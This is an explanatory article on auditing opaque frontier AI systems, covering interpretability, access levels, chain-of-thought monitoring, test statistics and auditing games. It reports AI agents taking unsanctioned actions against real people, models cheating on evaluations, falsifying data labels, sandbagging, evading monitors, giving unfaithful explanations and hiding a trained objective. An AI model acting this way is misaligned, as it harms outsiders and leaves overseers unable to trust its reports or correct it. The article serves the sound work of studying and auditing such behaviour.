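# When to audit and restrict powerful AI systems whose workings are opaque

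## What makes an AI system opaque, and what is an audit of one?

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that take in text, images or other data and return an output, usually text. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but not the rules it uses to answer. An AI system is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot reliably tell why it produced a given output. Frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best current performance, are opaque even to the companies that build them. One response is an audit, in which someone independent of the developer checks the system, or the developer's claims about it, against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Another is to restrict the system by limiting what it may do or who may use it, or by not letting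 it run at all.

### From weights to words

Software splits a language model's input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Small units called neurons do much of the computation in each layer. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves others unchanged. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes on to the next layer. If the inputs are 4 and 5 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. Other components, called attention heads, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a high-scoring token, often with some deliberate randomness,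 adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations change with every input. Training sets the weights, which start at random values. The network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and training shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later rounds reward the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Nobody chooses any particular weight. Developers design the rules of training, not the behaviour that results, as OpenAI explained in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The product is a tangle of billions of connections.

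Anyone who holds all the weights can replay every step that produced an answer, but this complete record is nearly useless for explaining why the model gave that answer. Suppose a model advises a bank to turn down a loan, and the applicant wants to know whether her postcode counted against her and what would have changed the result. The replay consists of billions of multiplications, none of them labelled "postcode". The bank can change the postcode and run the model again, but that only shows whether the postcode mattered in her case. An engineer also can't go through the neurons one at a time and write down what each is for, because in an ordinary network, according to OpenAI, each neuron connects to thousands of others and most seem to do many unrelated jobs.

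Researchers can sometimes find the reason for a model's behavior. OpenAI trained small models with nearly all the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron kept only a few dozen connections, and then reduced each model to the smallest set of parts that could still do a given task. One task was to close a quotation mark in computer code, where a string that opens with a single quote must end with a single quote. In the remaining circuit, one signal detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at the task when the circuit's few connections are removed. The explanation is short, and people can use it to predict what the model will do with a string nobody has tried. But these models are much smaller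 than frontier models, large parts of them remain unexplained, and the extra sparseness makes a model of a given size less capable.

Many current models also write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This text may or may not reflect what determined the answer. OpenAI currently finds it informative about things such as deception, but still calls full reliance on it brittle.

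### Three sources of opacity

In her 2016 paper "How the machine 'thinks'", the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three things that people conflate when they call an algorithm opaque. The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides how a system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people could not read the code if they had it. The third is complexity, which remains even when an expert can see everything, because large-scale calculation does not break down into steps a person would recognise. Burrell worked with spam filters and handwriting recognition, but her distinction is still useful for today's vastly larger models.

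Disclosure fixes opacity caused by secrecy, and it doesn't have to be public. Opacity caused by a lack of expertise calls for hiring or training people who can read the material. Neither remedy helps much when the cause is complexity. The remaining options are to research the model itself or decide how to proceed without an explanation.

An auditor is, in effect, an expert to whom the company gives access to confidential information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for auditing on the grounds that publishing more would not be enough, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. This argument addresses secrecy and lack of expertise, but an auditor who has both access and expertise still faces the same complexity as the developer's own staff.

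Two episodes show why the difference matters in practice. In both, a chatbot kept bringing up something nobody had asked about, so they would have looked much the same to a user.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours steering conversations on the social network X towards the "white genocide" conspiracy theory, even when a user had asked about a baseball player's statistics. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), somebody had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 in the morning to the bot's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its prompts, to add checks so that no employee could change them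 without review (whoever did it had got round the existing review), and to staff a round-the-clock team for incidents that its automated systems miss. An auditor of this incident would want the prompt, the log of changes to it and an interview with whoever had permission to edit it, but would not need to understand the model's internal workings.

The other case was harder to explain. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after that model's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Neither secrecy nor a lack of expertise stood in OpenAI's way, but it still had to investigate to find the cause. It traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal meant to mark good answers also favoured creature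 metaphors. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", and a feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the "Nerdy" personality. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data.

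Publishing GPT-5.1's weights and prompts on launch day would not have explained why it kept mentioning goblins, while nobody needed interpretability researchers to understand Grok's prompt. The goblin investigation explains where the habit came from, but not what inside the network leads the model to mention a goblin in a particular sentence. That gap matters little for a verbal tic, but it would matter much more for a habit such as hiding errors.

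### Audit, evaluation, monitoring

People use "audit" loosely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies it to structured evaluations that identify risks and show how well a model meets given requirements. Brundage and colleagues distinguish audits from evaluations and verification, which is more useful here. An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as asking a model five hundred questions about laboratory methods and counting the correct answers. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in a training run. An audit can draw on both. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate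 or that the organisation meets a standard.

That definition depends heavily on the standard, which may be a law, customary good practice in the industry or the developer's own published policy. If a developer's policy is to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks and to hold back any that scores above a set line, an evaluator runs the test. An auditor also checks whether the company ran it on the model it released, whether the test could have caught the problem, and what management did with the result. Without a standard, there is little to audit. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before releasing a system. An auditor could confirm that claim, but doing so would benefit nobody. Audits also differ in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence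 an audit's conclusion deserves.

Monitoring continues after the auditor has reported, to detect changes that could invalidate the earlier conclusion. Such changes come quickly in AI systems because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions fail. For example, even a thorough audit of Grok that ended the evening before its prompt changed would have been out of date by the next morning.

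### What an auditor can reach

How much an auditor can learn depends on how much access the developer gives her. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and Casper and colleagues define them for AI. With black-box access, she can only write inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token, or some of its activations. White-box access gives her all of the model's weights, activations and gradients (which show how the result would shift if each weight changed slightly) and lets her train the model further.

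They add a category that cuts across these, "outside-the-box" access, meaning the documents, source code, training data and internal test results that surround a model. This access remedies secrecy, while white-box access is an attempt to deal with complexity, and neither replaces the other. An auditor who has all of a model's weights may not know what the company trained it on, and the answer to the goblin question lay mostly in rewards and training data. Among the many things a company could show an auditor, Brundage and colleagues include board minutes, records of computing use, user complaints and casual conversations with employees.

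*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) rightly treats time as another separate matter, since full access to a model for one afternoon is of little use. In the practices it surveyed, some outside evaluators got no access before release, some got less than a week, and others got more than twenty working days.

The terms are not quite settled. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's chain of thought as black-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues list it under grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for the access of a business that runs another company's model and holds the logs, the prompts and the records of what the system did, but none of the model's internals. It also puts training data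 under white-box access, but Casper and colleagues would call access to such data outside-the-box. A reader who sees "grey-box audit" in a press release therefore needs to know what access the auditors had because, as Casper and colleagues argue, nobody can interpret an audit's result without knowing the access and methods behind it.

Black-box testing is more than a fallback for auditors who cannot get better access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for any informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, works regardless of the system's internal design, and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the model behaves the same way under test as in use.

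### Power and restriction

A model is a file of numbers and can do nothing by itself. A system is the model together with the software, accounts and machines around it, and its power is what this setup enables it to do. That power depends partly on the system's reach, which is the number of people who use it and rely on its answers. It also depends on tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code, a connection to the internet, and permissions to read particular files, send email or move money. Two other factors are autonomy, meaning how many steps the system takes before a person has to approve one, and computing resources, which limit how many copies can run at once and for how long.

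Power in this sense differs from capability. A model that a hundred testers use through a chat window is just as capable when it is given a company's email password and left running overnight, but it can then do more harm. A model can also be powerful without a public launch. One that only its developer's staff use may have access to the developer's code and machines, which is why Brundage and colleagues argue that models can cause harm even if no outside customer ever uses them.

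A restriction is any reduction in a system's power, from taking away one tool or requiring approval before a payment to switching the system off. Two of the larger restrictions are withdrawal, in which the developer stops offering the system to new users, and recall, in which the developer disables it for existing users. Both require the developer to still control the weights. Once a company has released the weights for anyone to download, it can stop distributing them but can't take back the copies people already have.

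One advantage of restricting an opaque system is that nobody has to explain how it works first. An engineer can cut off its internet connection without understanding any of its neurons. But this also ends whatever good the system was doing with the connection, and the engineer may never learn whether the system had a fault.

Developers, their customers and governments therefore face two decisions. They must decide whether learning more about a system through an audit is worth the money, the delay and the exposure of secrets. They must also decide whether to restrict the system, given what they know at the time. Either can happen without the other. A developer or a regulator may restrict a system after an incident, or as a precaution, before any auditor has looked at it. OpenAI, for example, retired the "Nerdy" personality without an audit. An audit may also find nothing wrong, or find something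 that the developer can repair. According to Brundage and colleagues, tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. An audit doesn't restrict a system unless somebody with authority over the system acts on the conclusion.

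## What can an auditor learn from a system's answers and behaviour?

The simplest way for an auditor to investigate a language model is to ask it how it reached an answer. This requires only black-box access, and the model will almost always give a fluent reply. The auditor can also give the model tasks and record what it does. Both methods are useful only to the extent that the model's explanations and test behaviour match what it does the rest of the time.

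### Asking for an explanation

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers had also traced the calculation inside the network and found a different method. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, and another worked like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network combined the two results to get 95.

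Carrying the 1 is a correct way to add, so anyone who checked the model's explanation for errors would find none, even though the model had used a different method. The researchers think the model learned to add by one process and learned to explain addition separately, by imitating people's explanations of how they add in its training text. If the loan applicant from the earlier example asked the model whether her postcode had counted against her, it might likewise describe how a loan officer would reason.

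A chain of thought deserves more trust than an explanation given after the answer, because the model writes it before answering and can use it to reach the answer. But the model can also use information that never appears in the text.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried in 2025 to measure how often that happens. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it on more models. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models in training for picking wrong answers that matched the hints. The models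 learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead.

These percentages don't generalize well from one experiment to another. Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, and the rate was not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 74.8 percent of cases, nearly double the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, his grader counted more things as an acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between the two studies. Even on the same 10,276 answers, one automated grading method put the overall rate at 69.7 percent and another at 82.6 percent.

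The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key in 79.4 percent of cases, but a hint about their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 percent. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. On this evidence, a chain of thought is more likely to reveal that a model broke a rule than that something ordinary, such as the postcode in a loan application, influenced it.

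An auditor who sees only final answers learns far less than one who also sees the chain of thought. Young searched for words that revealed the hint and found them in roughly 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. What an audit finds can therefore depend on whether the developer hands over the chain of thought.

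Zaman and Srivastava, whose July 2026 paper Exame describes, think the hint experiments make models look worse than they are, because a hint can shape the written steps even if the text never names it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were rated faithful by other measures. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful explanations even on standard test questions with no hints added. One sign of unfaithfulness is a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. Models that produce long chains of thought did better but were still not entirely faithful.

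### Reading the reasoning for warning signs

A chain of thought can reveal a model's misbehaviour even if it leaves out some of the model's reasoning. To find out whether a coding agent is cheating, for example, an auditor needs to see only enough of its reasoning to spot the cheating. Researchers call this property monitorability, and it is looser than a requirement that the chain of thought give a full account. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues recommended that developers monitor chains of thought alongside their other safety methods. They warned that some misbehaviour would go undetected and that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

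Training could make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write good-looking reasoning without otherwise changing its behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally rewarded models based on their reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that Anthropic exposed chains of thought to graders in 8 percent of the reward-based training episodes for three of its models. At OpenAI, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI checked whether this had made the model's reasoning harder to monitor and found no damage that it could measure. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, mostly accepted this finding, but noted that the measurements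 could miss a small and specific change, such as a model no longer mentioning bad intentions that it rarely mentioned anyway. It roughly guessed that there was a 3 percent chance of a change like that.

The outlook for monitorability got worse during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the models' lack of control over their reasoning as a point in favour of monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) then reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI adds that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring,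 and that Astra violates security restrictions less often than Sol did.

Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) which suggest that the length of task it can manage this way grew about tenfold. OpenAI is still looking for the reason its model's explanations became less useful. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chains of thought in training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture don't explain the increase in control.

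By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that better initial training and some architectural changes help models reason without writing their reasoning down, while reward-based training and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. These training methods and architectural changes are ordinary ways to improve a model, so a developer may lose monitorability even if it never grades a chain of thought. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) similarly reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening.

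Reviewers don't always catch more violations when they have more text to read. According to Exame, AISI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, review records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. The reviewing model missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. A persuasive rationale may have led the reviewer to excuse an action that it should have questioned, and AISI notes that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other experiments, however, monitors caught problems in the chain of thought that they had missed when they saw only the actions.

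An auditor can best use a model's account of itself as a source of leads. If the model writes that it will fake a test result, she can check what it did next. She learns much less from the absence of such a statement, and less with Astra than with Sol. Explanations also often imply predictions that she can test. If a model denies that the postcode affected its decision, for example, she can change the postcode in a thousand applications and count how many decisions change. Some self-reports pass this kind of test. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly.

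### What a clean test result proves

Counting changed decisions is a behavioural test, and we can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much evidence a perfect score on such a test provides.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks. An auditor draws n tasks at random, runs them independently and sees no failures. Each test had a chance of 1 − p of coming out clean, so the chance that all n would is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean sweep becomes. By convention, the 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sweep would happen only one time in twenty:

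(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, an auditor can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03 percent. For a system that handles 100 million tasks a day, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the auditor would need 300 million clean tests, or three days of the system's entire traffic.

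How much this matters depends on how harmful the failure is. An auditor doesn't need to run 300 million tests to rule out an occasional mention of a goblin. But an agent that deleted customers' files 30,000 times a day would be a disaster, and 10,000 clean tests give little assurance against that.

The rule also assumes that whoever grades the tests notices every failure. If the grader catches only a share s of them, the bound grows to 3/(sn). For example, in its largest test of Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor raised no flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. The upper bound on the rate of such actions is about one in 18,000 if the monitor catches every case, and about one in 9,000 if it catches half.

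### When tests do not resemble use

That derivation depends mainly on the assumption that the auditor "draws n tasks at random" from those the system will really face. Usually she can't do this, so she writes scenarios or takes them from last month's traffic, and runs each one many times.

Repeating one test many times tells an auditor little about how a system behaves in other situations. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran one scenario with Astra 20,000 times, using prompts that explained why inaccurate data would do harm, and the model never falsified a label. By the rule of three, the rate of falsification in that scenario is below 0.015 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That bound doesn't apply to other scenarios, and Apollo used six test environments in all. If an auditor drew six situations at random from everything a model will encounter and found no bad behaviour in any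 of them, the exact upper bound on the share of situations that produce bad behaviour would be 39 percent at the same confidence level, however many times she repeated each test.

Long agent tasks make this worse, because an agent takes hundreds of steps and each depends on earlier ones. Suppose the 10,000 clean tests each covered a single step. A failure rate of 0.03 percent per step becomes 1 − 0.9997⁵⁰⁰, or about 14 percent, over a task of 500 steps. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but real errors cluster, so the true figure could be lower or higher. Longer tasks also put the agent in more varied situations, with odd error messages, half-finished work and sometimes other agents. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluation, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each widening of scope, from a model to a system to several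 agents, adds more sources of variation to the result.

OpenAI made a serious attempt to close the gap by replaying real coding tasks. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had Astra write a new last turn, and used another language model to simulate the tools. A judge model that saw the original and the replay picked the replay as the real one 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart. But a mix of other models had generated the original traffic, so the replay can't show where Astra's own choices would have led over a long task.

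Small changes in a test can also produce large changes in the result. AISI put Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI reworded them to rule out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. An auditor who tested only one of these wordings would report a rate of either 12 percent or 0.4 percent. In practice the rate depends on what customers write in their instructions, so neither figure is the single correct one.

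### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, a difficulty engineers don't face when they load-test a bridge. Researchers usually measure this evaluation awareness by counting how often a model writes in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. In OpenAI's replay, Astra did so in 9.6 percent of tasks, against 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. In Apollo's more artificial scenarios, the rate was 41.1 percent at one setting for how long the model reasons and 50.6 percent at a higher one. GPT-5.5 had reached 27.7 percent at the lower setting. Exame reports that in a November study by OpenAI, six models voiced the suspicion in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts on one test, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real coding work.

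The last of those ranges means that models also suspect tests where there are none. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being graded will make the system look safer than it is. A model that mistakes a real company's server for a simulation may do real damage, as OpenAI also mentions. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, some models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they exceeded the limits set for them.

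It is harder to measure how much this awareness changes behaviour. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that awareness doesn't account for the whole improvement, but the exclusion catches only suspicions that the models wrote down, and Astra's chain of thought omits more than its predecessor's did. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to test it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe that nobody is watching.

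### One set of runs, three scores

A test result also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, uses a figure called the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR calculates the figure from the model's results on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

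METR (2026) tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it excluded them, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work.

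METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Arguably they also measure different things. A company that wants to know how much honest work Sol can do should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could achieve if it ignored the rules has reason to count at least some of it as skill, since breaking out of a task's constraints is hard too. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

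### The 122 runs

A month later, AISI's own testing revealed behaviour that nobody had set out to test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

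Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs. Even if we treat those five as a single model, by the rule of three their incident rate could still be close to 7 percent.

These percentages are less reliable than they look, though, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the task, which made it seem to have no legitimate solution. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it can't yet tell when they understood that their targets were real. But some agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

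AISI noticed because its security staff saw unusual data leaving a test machine. The challenge tested whether an agent could break into a simulated network, and an auditor who read only the scores could easily have missed what else the agents did. A full record of each agent's actions, which AISI then searched with automated tools and expert readers, made the discovery possible.

### Faults that tests do find

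Professional evaluators know these limits and still defend their work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about a model outside the specific settings of a test. He also thinks tests have produced fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, said that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

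The record supports them, at least for some faults. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tests in OpenAI's system card, including one by Apollo. OpenAI built the trap in the third row after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked another company during a test.

| Fault | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
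| Tried to get past an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked an off-limits server planted as a trap | 55.4% | 0% |
| Made unauthorised transactions in simulated office software | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Falsified data labels in a research task | 36% | 0.17% |

These faults could be found without looking inside Sol because they were common, the test situations provoked them, and the evidence was in the record of what the model did. That record would show, for example, whether a payment was made without approval. Tests are reliable for finding faults of this kind. They are also reliable for comparing two versions of a model on the same tasks, because a flaw in the test will often affect both. Tests can also establish that a model has a dangerous ability. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the network, but a model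 that fails may only have lacked the right tools or enough time.

Behavioural tests are much weaker at finding rare faults, as the rule of three shows, and faults that appear only in situations no tester thought of. They are also less reliable when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI concedes that if a model does poor work on a safety experiment, its actions alone can't settle whether it held back or wasn't able to do better.

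METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, reasoning that since OpenAI had caught and reported cheating and concealment, it would probably have caught something worse. METR added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released less than three months later, has fewer faults in every row of the table, although it drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials in OpenAI's replay. It also recognises tests more often and is harder to monitor. OpenAI built some of these tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned the answers to them, which is some evidence of a real improvement. But an auditor who sees only answers and behaviour has no good way to tell how much of the drop comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests, unless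 someone plants a known fault for auditors to find, as researchers do in auditing games.

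## What does access to the internals add?

Running more tests of the same kind won't expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's activations, which may show that it is treating an input as a possible test even if it never writes this down. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, partly because an auditor who has the weights can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study the mechanism behind an answer, and train the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Outside auditors seldom get to do any of this, since they generally have only black-box access before a release, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025).

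Researchers have since tried to measure how much the extra access helps by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. So far the results are more mixed than you would expect from the argument for access.

### Reading activations and changing them

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained to give hints about a secret word, "smile", without ever writing it. They then applied the logit lens, which uses the model's final step, where it produces token scores, on an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer from there. While the model was writing its hints, "smile" received a high probability around layers 30 to 37.

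Those researchers were looking for a single word, but an auditor with a broader question, such as whether a model is being deceptive, can train a probe. She collects activations from examples labelled honest or deceptive, then fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the deceptive examples. With only two activations per example and weights of 2 and −1, activations of 3 and 1 score 5, while activations of 1 and 4 score −2, so a threshold of zero separates them. A linear probe like this is in effect one extra neuron attached from outside. However, it learns whatever separates the examples. If the deceptive ones happen to contain more negations, such as "not", the probe may detect negation instead of deception.

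A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the tangled activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder computes

f = max(0, Wh + b) and ĥ = Df + c

where f is the list of features and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from them. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this sum small:

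‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part grows when the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones, the second grows when many features are active, and λ sets the balance between them. The auditor (or another language model) then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guesses a label from them, such as "AI regulation".

Probes and autoencoders show that some pattern goes along with a behaviour, but the pattern may not cause it. To check, the auditor can steer the model. She takes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the reply in them is honest, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. She adds the difference to the model's activations while it answers a new question and compares the result with its normal answer. If the answer changes as she predicted, she has better evidence that the pattern causes the behaviour. But steering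 also puts the model into a state it might never reach by itself.

Auditors can also look for clues in the training data. An auditor who notices an odd habit can search by meaning, rather than exact words, for documents that might have taught it, much as OpenAI did with the goblins.

### One hidden objective, four teams

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the main test of these methods in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, programs that score answers during training in place of human raters. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this training worked and repeats it on Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model.

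The training had three stages. In the first, the model read invented documents about some fifty supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with needless decimal places or a film recommendation at the end. In the second, the researchers trained it to exploit all but five of these biases. In the replication, it began to exploit those five as well, though it had only read about them, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. The last stage trained it to hide this aim when questioned.

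*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four human teams then investigated the original model, and three found its objective. The model hid its objective well, but not perfectly. When Marks and colleagues had it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, instead of chatting with it, 11.4 percent of its continuations revealed something about reward-model biases. An auditor who drew 20 such samples independently would have a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.886²⁰) of seeing at least one revealing continuation, though she would still have to recognise it as a clue. In the replication, this method revealed almost nothing after the last stage of training.

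In the replicated model, a sparse autoencoder found one feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, whether by adding decimals or by recommending a film, and also when it read the invented documents. In ordinary text the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical material, so its label was unlikely to reveal the objective, and the researchers aren't sure that finding it would have helped an auditing team. The interpretability audit in the original experiment had an advantage because its autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents. An auditor of a real model can't count on having an autoencoder trained on text related to the model's fault.

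### Replacing the teams with agents

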